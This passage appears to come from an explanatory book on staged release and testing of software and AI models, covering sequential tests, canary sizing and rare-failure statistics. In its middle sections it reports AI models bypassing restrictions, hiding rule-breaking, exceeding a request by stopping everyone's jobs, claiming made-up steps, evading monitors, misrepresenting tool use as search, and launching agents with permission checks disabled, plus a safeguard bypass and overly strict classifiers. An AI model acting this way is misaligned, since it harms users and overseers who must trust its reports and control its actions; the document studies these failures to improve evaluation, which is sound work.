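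Statisticians call tests that allow repeated looks *sequential tests*. One type works like a bet. Suppose the old and new versions handle equal numbers of requests, and a gambler starts with £1 and always stakes a fifth of his money, at even odds, on the next complaint coming from the new version. Each complaint multiplies his money by 1.2 if it comes from the new version and by 0.8 if it comes from the old one. If the new version is no worse, the next complaint is no more likely to come from it than from the old one, so the odds don't favour him. His chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most one in twenty, however long he plays. The company can therefore check his total after every complaint and raise the alarm at £20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole trial.

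If the new version draws 300 complaints a day, six in ten complaints come from its customers, and the gambler reaches £20 after an average of about 150 complaints, which takes roughly seven hours. In the simulation with 100 looks, three tests built on the same principle gave false alarms about 2% of the time.

A drawback of a sequential test is that it needs stronger evidence at any given moment than a test run once at the end. A compromise is to schedule the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With seven equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.3% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

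Lindon and colleagues think comparing averages is too crude. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film, and a new version can leave the average delay unchanged while a few viewers wait much longer. Their test therefore compares the whole spread of delays. Even this test would miss some errors in the waiver example. If the new version gives 100 fluent writers the waivers that 100 freelancers should have had, the number and size of the waivers stay the same.

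### Choosing the size of the next step

LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and on average each went through four steps of about six days each. Xu and colleagues thought this was often too slow, and that slower was not always safer. For example, if a change cuts revenue by 1%, showing it to 10% of users for two weeks would lose more money than showing it to 50% for two days, and only the second trial is large enough to detect the loss.

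Their program therefore calculates a risk for each possible next step, from a list of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. It multiplies the relative change in whatever the company is measuring by the share of traffic that the change affects and by the share of users in the next step. Suppose the new assistant raises complaints by 20% among the self-employed, who send 5% of requests. The risk of going to 25% is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.25%. If the company tolerates a risk of 0.4%, the step goes ahead, even though complaints rise by the full 20% among self-employed customers on the new version. LinkedIn guards against this by setting a minimum value for the share of traffic used in the calculation. With a minimum of 10%, the risk is 0.5% and the step does not go ahead. But the company can make this calculation only if it counts the self-employed separately.

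In the early steps, LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance that the program will widen the release of a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance that it will stop an acceptable one, because LinkedIn's other systems catch bad changes quickly. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the program recommends widening the release. Lonkar's rule instead keeps the old version in place until the evidence for the new one is good enough. LinkedIn's default seems reasonable for a new font, but Lonkar's looks better for hardship waivers, because an error that affects few customers will often leave the data inconclusive.

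Xu and colleagues replayed the program on 484 past experiments. It recommended widening 58% of them from 5% after one day, and a full week of data would have reversed none of these recommendations. In the replay, the experiments that reached 50% took a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The replay shows that the advice was stable, but the first day's data and the full week's came from the same measures, so neither would have revealed an error that those measures missed.

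Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set one budget for the whole release. The company decides in advance how much harm it can tolerate, say £10,000 in wrongful fees, and what chance of exceeding that sum it will accept, say 5%. Before each step their algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates from the earlier steps how much more harm the new version does per request than the old one, and how uncertain that estimate is.
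2. It estimates how much of the budget is left.
3. It finds the largest group, up to half of all users, for which the chance of overspending stays within this step's part of the 5%.
4. If even a very small group is too risky, it gives the new version to nobody.

If the release has five steps, each is allowed about a 1% chance of overspending. Suppose £9,000 of the budget remains and the best estimate of the harm is 2p per request, with a standard error of 3p. There is then about a 1% chance that the true figure is above 9p, so the next group can be about 100,000 requests (£9,000 divided by 9p). This leaves out the smaller uncertainty from chance differences between customers. If the standard error were half as large, the group could be about 164,000 requests. The release therefore speeds up as the company learns more, unless it learns that the new version is harmful.

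The rule limits the probability of overspending, but not the average loss or how far over budget a bad release could go. In most of the simulations the algorithm overspent about 1.2% of the time, well below its 5% limit. It failed when the harm grew from one step to the next, because it chooses each group using evidence from earlier ones. The harm could grow in this way if a hard winter pushed more customers into difficulty during the release.

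The result also depends on what the company counts as harm. Its accounts record a wrongly charged fee as income. If the budget capped lost revenue instead of wrongful fees, a version that refused every freelancer would appear to save money, and the algorithm would recommend going straight to 50%.

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) deals with this by making a company decide how much of one aim it would give up for another. Under its rule, the company launches the new version if the expected loss from launching is lower than from rolling back. The waiver company would have to write down how much revenue justifies one wrongful fee. Any such figure is open to argument, but people could see it and object.

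### When the new version is a model or an agent

Researchers developed most of these methods for ordinary software, which changes only when a developer changes it. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by using other programs, may change itself by storing memories or rewriting its own instructions. Lonkar wants developers to freeze a candidate during its canary, because if it changes, they are no longer monitoring the version that passed the tests. A candidate that changes normally has to start again.

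Lonkar also worries about slow decline. If each release is allowed to wrongly refuse one more freelancer in a hundred than the last, ten acceptable releases can add up to ten more wrongful refusals in every hundred. Lonkar proposes comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version, and counting the permitted losses whenever the reference changes.

Rollback is harder too. Alenezi (2026) argues in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* that developers should roll back the model together with its code, data, instructions and software environment. Suppose the old assistant read customers' monthly income and the new one reads their yearly income. If the company restores the old model but keeps the new data feed, the old model will treat £18,000 a year as £18,000 a month and refuse nearly everyone. AWS lists two alternatives for when rollback is not the best option. A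 fallback replaces the model with a simple rule, such as waiving every fee under £20, and a "roll through" moves on to the next version.

Even a complete rollback may not restore safe operation. When Qin and colleagues disturbed upgrades that were already running in the robot experiments, for example with sensor noise, rollback succeeded only about 80% of the time. By the sixth round, an unsafe upgrade was active in 60% of runs that installed every upgrade immediately and in none that used the full set of stages. The robot completed 67% of its tasks with the stages and 73% without them, a gap that might be due to chance. However, the researchers had planted the faults themselves. The initial screening caught all 18 faults of the kinds it was built to find and none of the six marginal ones, which passed to the later stages.

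A model can also get worse while nobody touches it, because the world changes. If a recession brings new kinds of hardship, the company might retrain the assistant on recent cases. That would be a mistake if the apparent change came from a fault that recorded every customer's income as zero. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a procedure with three responses:

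- Retrain if there are signs of change, enough recent cases with known right answers, and a large enough fall in accuracy.
- Alert a person if there are signs of trouble but the other conditions for retraining do not hold.
- Roll back if a retrained model does clearly worse than the old one in its canary, does worse than a crude guess, or is receiving corrupted data.

Their canary sends a fifth of requests to the retrained model, then all of them, with the old model kept as a backup. They tested the procedure on 13 streams of data, including electricity prices and flight delays. Simply retraining often did best when it was cheap. Removing the canary improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining cost more, the full procedure beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within a certain range of costs.

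The canary did badly mainly because it takes time, and an outdated model keeps making mistakes until it is replaced. This is an argument against long stages. It applies less well to waivers, because the experiments counted every error equally and the right answer was always available after a short delay, whereas the company may never find out whether it was right to refuse a particular freelancer.

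### Stages that limit something other than users

In the best-known early staged release of a language model, OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and when OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It first published a version with 124 million weights, followed by larger ones in May and August. It published the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Between releases, outside researchers studied how well people and software could detect the model's writing.

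One weakness of the method was that a small model may not show what a large one makes possible. Another was that OpenAI could not recall weights that people had downloaded, so it could delay the next release but not undo an earlier one. Nor did it fully control the timing, since two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size in August. Developers now rarely release a model size by size as a precaution. Some publish several sizes together, and others keep their models on their own servers, where they can still withdraw them.

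Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a first group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and a New York Times columnist described one in which it declared its love for him. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On 17 February it capped use at five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Four days later it raised the caps to six and 60, and by June it had raised them to 30 and 300.

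A smaller first group might not have prevented this if its members had mostly asked short search questions. The cap on conversation length limited everyone to the kind of use that had gone well, and Microsoft could then raise it gradually. Chat services now usually allow long conversations, and their remaining caps mostly ration computing power and separate free from paid plans.

With agents, developers more often limit permissions. The waiver assistant could begin by drafting decisions for staff to approve, then waive small fees by itself, and only later write to customers or change their payment dates. Lonkar lists other limits, such as how many actions an agent may take and how long it may run. A canary release to a share of users may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but an agent that can alter records may need a shadow run or human approval first. Many coding agents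 now ask for approval before they run a risky command and let the user turn these requests off. The user then decides when the agent moves to the next stage, often after seeing only a few of its actions.

### A crash and a quiet misreading

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers it protects. The file caused CrowdStrike's software to try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, including those of airlines and hospitals.

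CrowdStrike had tested the file, but a bug in its checking program let the fault through. At the time, it released new versions of its main software in stages but sent files of this type to everyone at once, because they describe new methods of attack and customers want protection quickly. If it had sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault would have been clear without a statistical test, because the other computers would have kept running. CrowdStrike has since introduced stages for these files as well.

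The waiver assistant could fail without any such sign. Suppose the new version has learned to recognise hardship only when there is a letter from an employer or a doctor. It answers quickly, never crashes and costs what the company expected. It politely refuses a freelancer who has no letter, and the freelancer pays. Alenezi therefore wants developers to monitor the quality of a model's decisions as well as its speed and errors, but this requires someone who knows which decisions were right.

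The control group may not help either. It shows how the new version differs from the old one, and both versions probably learned from ratings by the same staff. If both refuse freelancers, the two groups complain at the same rate, so the sequential test correctly finds no difference and the phased-release algorithm recommends a larger step.

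## What a small trial can show about rare failures

Even when a comparison of two versions misses the refused freelancers, someone who read a few hundred decisions would probably find several of them. Other mistakes are so rare that a trial may not contain any. The case for staged release assumes that the trial is large enough to reveal the errors that matter, and a company can check much of this assumption with a short calculation before the trial begins.

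### The chance of seeing one failure

Suppose the new waiver assistant wrongly refuses a customer in one decision in 100,000 because it misreads a date. For example, it reads 3/4 on a hospital letter as 4 March instead of 3 April, and refuses a customer who was in hospital when her payment fell due.

Call that rate p. Each decision then has a chance of 1 − p of avoiding the mistake. If the decisions are independent, the chance that n of them all avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

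1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose an AI system fails in one of every 100,000 decisions, so the probability of failure per decision, p, is 0.00001. A 1% canary that handles 10,000 decisions a day has a 9.5% chance of including at least one failure in a day. To raise that chance to 95%, the company needs to run the canary for n decisions, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Here that means 300,000 decisions, or 30 days of the canary. After general release, the same failure rate would produce an average of ten failures a day.

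The canary in the company's plan lasts only a week, so it has about an even chance of containing a failure. If the week passes without one, the same rule excludes only failure rates above 3/n at 95% confidence, where n is the number of decisions. For 70,000 decisions, that limit is about one in 23,000, which would still allow 43 failures a day after general release.

All this assumes that the company recognises every failure. A hurried reviewer may see a letter with a date in the wrong month and agree with the refusal. If reviewers recognise one failure in five, the 30 days become 150. The week at 1% then has a 13% chance of revealing the mistake, and the week at 5% a 50% chance. The two weeks at 25% contain about 35 failures and would almost certainly reveal it, but only if people or software check all 3.5 million decisions. Even a long trial can miss failures that come in clusters, for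 instance when one hospital changes its letters.

Whether this matters depends on the harm. Ten wrongful £20 fees a day cost customers £200, and the company could reasonably release the assistant and refund people as they complain. The premise is harder to defend when one failure can be serious, as with an agent that can delete records or change security settings.

### A small rise in something common

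A single misread date is evidence of a fault as soon as someone notices it. Complaints are harder to interpret because customers complain about both versions. If 1% of requests led to a complaint under the old version and 1.1% do under the new one, general release will bring 1,000 extra complaints a day at a million requests a day. The company can't tell which complaints are the extra ones, so it has to compare totals, which also vary by chance.

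Statisticians usually plan such a comparison with the 5% threshold for false alarms and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. With an old rate p and a difference d, each group needs about

16p(1 − p)/d²

cases. The 16 is roughly twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 1.1% the formula gives about 158,000 cases per group, or 16 days at 10,000 a day. A fuller formula, which allows for the slightly greater variation at 1.1%, gives 163,000. By comparison, an unmistakable failure in one decision in 1,000 would need only 3,000 decisions, which the canary handles in about seven hours.

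The company needs a much smaller sample if it knows which users are affected. Suppose that freelancers send 1% of requests and account for the whole rise. Their complaint rate has then risen from 1% to 11%, and about 100 freelancers in each group are enough to detect it. The canary receives that many in a day. But a company that doesn't know which users are affected, and checks twenty types of user at the 5% level, should expect about one false alarm even if nothing is wrong.

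### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a very short trial of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before letting its own staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model, describes the trial in unusual detail.

Anthropic had previously opened new models to its staff as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, particularly at finding and exploiting security flaws, and staff would be using it as an agent inside the company's own systems. Anthropic therefore kept it out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers. (Outside the company it later went only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing.)

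During the 24 hours, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside it. The assessments included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model acts out scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
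- a measure of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. The warning signs were that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and the model became available to staff on 24 February.

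Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Early versions of the model bypassed restrictions to finish tasks, and in a few cases hid what they had done. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single job on a server, it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden aim. It changed the training several times in response, and nearly all the incidents involved versions earlier than the final one. The 24-hour review had caught none of the most worrying behaviour, which was found only in monitored use. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents either.

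One of the three reasons Anthropic gives for the miss is rarity, and the rule of 3/p shows how much rarity alone could explain. Anthropic reports most of the frequencies as upper limits, so the numbers in the last column are minimums.

| Behaviour in early versions | Reported frequency | Trials for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) | At least 30,000 |
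| Breaking a rule and trying to hide it | Under 0.001% of interactions | At least 300,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions | At least 1.5 million |
| Clear cover-ups that automated monitoring found in coding sessions | Under one in a million session records | At least 3 million |

Anthropic's full automated audit of a model consists of 2,300 sessions. If these resembled ordinary use, they would have a 2.3% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. The audit improves on those odds by choosing scenarios likely to cause trouble. However, the auditing model has difficulty faking very long sessions, and Anthropic expected the worst behaviour in long sessions. The test sessions were therefore not only few, but each may also have been less likely than a real session to show that behaviour.

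The second reason is that a small group of testers limits the damage a bad model can do but won't use it for as many tasks or in as many settings as the whole staff will. The third is that a 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures. More computing power would help with rare failures, and a longer review would help with the time limit. The lack of variety looks harder to fix, because the precaution depends on keeping the group small.

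Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and says it will repeat it for future models. It plans to rehearse the tests on an even earlier version, so that technical problems don't use up the 24 hours, and to run more of them in the agent tools that staff use. By April it had added real tools on isolated computers to the audit, along with scenarios that continue real sessions in which a model had behaved badly.

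Later system cards give more space to how far readers can trust the tests. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 has a section on the reliability of its alignment assessment, and the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds one on possible blind spots in the automated audit. The April card had a section on the review before internal use, but these two cards and the May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 do not. Monitoring of staff use continued to find problems that are hard to catch in a short trial. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety checks, or launched other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

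OpenAI also learned what to test for from real use, in its case with a model designed to work for long periods. After several incidents, it paused internal use and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests made the model behave more safely in use.

### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more out of each test request by estimating how likely the model is to give a bad answer to it, even if it usually gives a good one. Since requests differ, the chance of at least one bad answer becomes

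1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

with a separate probability for each request. Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how those will grow as the number of requests increases.

Suppose the waiver company tests 1,000 requests, running each one many times. A request at the edge of the worst 1% is wrongly refused once in 10,000 runs, and one at the edge of the worst 0.1% once in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so the second is three-quarters the size of the first. The method assumes that the logarithm keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. For the worst request in a million it would be about −2.9, or a probability of about 5%. On its first day of general release, the assistant would therefore probably meet a request that it gets wrong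 about one time in twenty, even though no request in the company's tests had failed nearly so often.

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They take its form from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as the highest flood in a century. Running every request thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so in most of their experiments they calculate the probability of one particular bad output directly from the model.

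The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also did well at predicting how likely a model was to choose actions such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, although these answers may differ from what a model does when it can act.

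A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry but less useful for setting a budget, since a company that expects ten failures a day might get one or a hundred. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and they relied on the assumption that test requests and later ones come from the same mix. The test set must also contain the kind of request that triggers the failure. If one request in 1,000 includes a hospital letter, there is a 37% chance that a test of 1,000 requests has none, and the trend among the other requests won't reveal the problem with dates.

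A company that suspects hospital letters are causing the date errors can test the assistant on those letters directly. If all the date errors involve such letters, the assistant gets one letter in 100 wrong. Testing it on 300 letters from the files would give a 95% chance of finding an error. The same chance would take 300,000 ordinary requests. Because letters make up one request in 1,000, dividing their error rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all requests.

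Finding rare failures without a suspicion of this sort is much harder. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for making a small language model produce a rare behaviour on demand, in the same variety of forms that it takes naturally. Good samples would show developers what a failure looks like and help them estimate how often it happens. The behaviours were simple, such as swearing or slipping into Chinese, with natural frequencies from about one in ten to one in 100,000. The researchers first collected a billion ordinary responses to get natural examples for comparison. No method matched these examples well while using little compute. Giving the model special instructions took little compute, but the results did not match well. Training the model on natural examples worked better once the total passed about a million runs, but most of that compute went into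 finding the examples.

### Replaying past requests

The waiver company can get a much larger sample from its own records. It received about 30 million requests last month, and it can run the new version on all of them without affecting customers. About 300 of the answers will contain the date error. The size of this replay is limited only by the records and the computing budget, because it doesn't have to wait for new requests as a shadow run does.

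Staff still have to find the 300 date errors. If the new version disagrees with the old one on one request in 200, there are 150,000 disagreements to review. Assuming the old version read the dates correctly, all 300 errors are among them, or one in every 500. By the rule of 3/p, staff would have to read 1,500 disagreements for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, or 7,500 if they recognise only one error in five. Reading 7,500 at a hundred a day would take 75 days.

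*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model on past conversations before releasing it. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for known types of bad behaviour, and an automated audit looks for new types. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurements on the new model's real conversations to see how good the predictions were.

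OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools, and fixed the predictions before they looked at the real rates. Across the releases, they compared the replay method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on 13 cases in which a rate had changed by at least half. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

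For GPT-5.4, the replay was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, mainly because many of the rates had barely changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. A larger sample would not have helped, because most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. However, an audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

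OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. At the June 2025 rate of about 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure that occurred once in 200,000 messages would happen about 13,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of including it, the same as the waiver company's chance of catching the date error in one day of its canary. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as with the hospital letters, but that requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

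Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and an unreleased model that took them on live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using old session records, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. When the simulator had all these aids, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time. Anthropic's 24-hour review also included a replay of coding requests and still missed the worst behaviour, so relying on replay alone would be risky.

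Outside researchers do not have a company's private records, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that public records can partly replace them. They replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. For recent models, the predicted rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones. The errors were far larger for behaviour involving agents, which rarely appear in such old conversations. Sheahan and Carroll also note that, by the rule of 3/p, 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour only if its true rate is at least about 0.003%.

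### What a clean result establishes

Developers sometimes draw strong conclusions from tests in which little went wrong. In November 2026 Google DeepMind concluded in its safety reports for two Gemini 4 models that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman replied on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the reports do not show that the risk of people losing control of the models is low. Their objection depends on the difference between failing to find a danger and showing that it is small. By the rule of 3/p, a thousand tests without a failure are compatible with one failure in every 330 uses, even if the tests are perfectly realistic.

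The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative in its tests. AISI added that this was not enough to conclude that the models never would in real use, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested.

A developer can answer that its case for low risk rests on more than tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published seven months before Redwood's criticism, argues that a model does harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. If tests could show that a model makes such attempts in at most one session in 10,000, and monitoring and security stopped 99% of them, at most one session in a million would end in harm. Anthropic also counts its experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign of dangerous goals,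 but gives this less weight than before because Mythos Preview was such a large advance.

This is a better argument than a clean test result, but multiplying the two figures is safe only if attempts that the tests miss are no more likely than others to get past the monitors. A model that is good at avoiding notice may evade both, and the 24-hour review had found Mythos Preview better at this than its predecessor. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, with Mythos 5.1, it had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

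### Why a court needs only one case

The appeal panel can discover the date error in one hearing, without needing 300,000 decisions. The customer knows that she was in hospital on 3 April, so she appeals and shows the letter. That is enough to establish the mistake, whether or not it has happened to anyone else.

A wrongly refused customer can recognise the failure when it happens to her, but her appeal does not make the first failure happen any sooner. In a 1% canary, the company will still wait ten days for one on average. If every wrongly refused customer appealed, the company would need the 30 days of the original calculation. If only one in five appealed, it would need 150 days, as it did with the inattentive reviewers, but it would have far fewer files to read.

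One appeal cannot show how common the error is. A court might wait years for similar cases, but the company can search its records for every hospital letter with an ambiguous date and test the assistant on all of them that afternoon. For rare failures, an easy way to appeal may therefore help the company more than a larger canary.

This works only when the failure harms someone who can notice it. The researchers whose jobs Mythos Preview stopped had an obvious reason to complain. When an early version hid what it had done, perhaps nobody knew enough to complain, so Anthropic had to rely on its monitoring.

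## Whether the first users resemble the later ones

A small trial could miss the waiver assistant's date error because it included few hospital letters, and a longer trial would have caught it. Other errors go undetected however long a trial runs, because the people they affect are not taking part. Adding more users of the same kind then makes the company's results more precise for that group, but does not show how the system works for the people left out.

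### A large trial of the wrong customers

The company's plan put a random 1% of all customers in the canary. Suppose that the engineers instead connect the new version only to the phone app, where they can switch it off within minutes. The app carries 90% of requests. Another 6% are letters that staff scan, and 4% are emails in languages other than English. The new version wrongly refuses 1% of the app requests, 10% of the letters and 15% of the foreign-language emails. Its error rate across all requests is

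0.90 × 1% + 0.06 × 10% + 0.04 × 15% = 2.1%,

or 21,000 wrongful refusals a day after general release.

If staff correctly checked 10,000 decisions from the app, they would estimate an error rate of about 1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. Checking a million would narrow the margin to 0.02 points, but the estimate would still be about 1%, less than half the true rate across all three channels. A random sample of 1,000 requests from those channels would contain about 21 wrongful refusals. The margin of error would be 0.9 points, which is usually narrow enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

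A company that knows which customers are missing can check 1,000 letters and 1,000 foreign-language emails as well as the 10,000 app requests, then weight each group's error rate by its share of the total, as in the sum above. This brings the margin of error back to about 0.2 points, now around the right figure. But weighting needs at least some requests from every group, and the company has to think of including groups such as people who write letters.

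### A model for defenders only

Developers sometimes deliberately exclude a group from the first users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in other people's software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, and another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. A criminal could use the same skill to break into systems. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to fix the flaws first.

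Anthropic announced the arrangement on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

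Anthropic did not plan to release this model to everyone. It hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards, and planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model, where a gap in them would do less damage.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

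The partners' work also showed that fixing software flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Most of the reports were recent, so more fixes were probably coming. Laboratory tests of the model would not have revealed this backlog.

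All this is good evidence that the model is useful to defenders, because the partners used it much as later defenders would. But the first partners were not typical. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations and noted that the first group had included few from industries such as power, water and healthcare. A hospital with old equipment may struggle to install fixes that Google can install in a day.

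The partners gave much less evidence about misuse. If one member of the public in 10,000 would try to use the model for an attack, a general release to a million people would let in about 100 attackers. Vetting is meant to keep those people out, so expanding from 50 vetted organisations to 200 adds hardly any, and a year without an attack by a partner would be almost no evidence about how those 100 would behave. The partners' results indicate what a skilled attacker could achieve with the model, but not how many people would try or whether safeguards would stop them. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders gained access in April despite the vetting, apparently without using it for attacks.

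### The release, withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic still said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, but had stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, and it set the classifiers so strictly that they also blocked many harmless requests.

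To judge whether the safeguards worked, Anthropic relied on attempts to get past them rather than on the Glasswing partners' good behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours on such attempts. Nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

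On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could do the same. Accounts conflict on how serious the finding was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced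 model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

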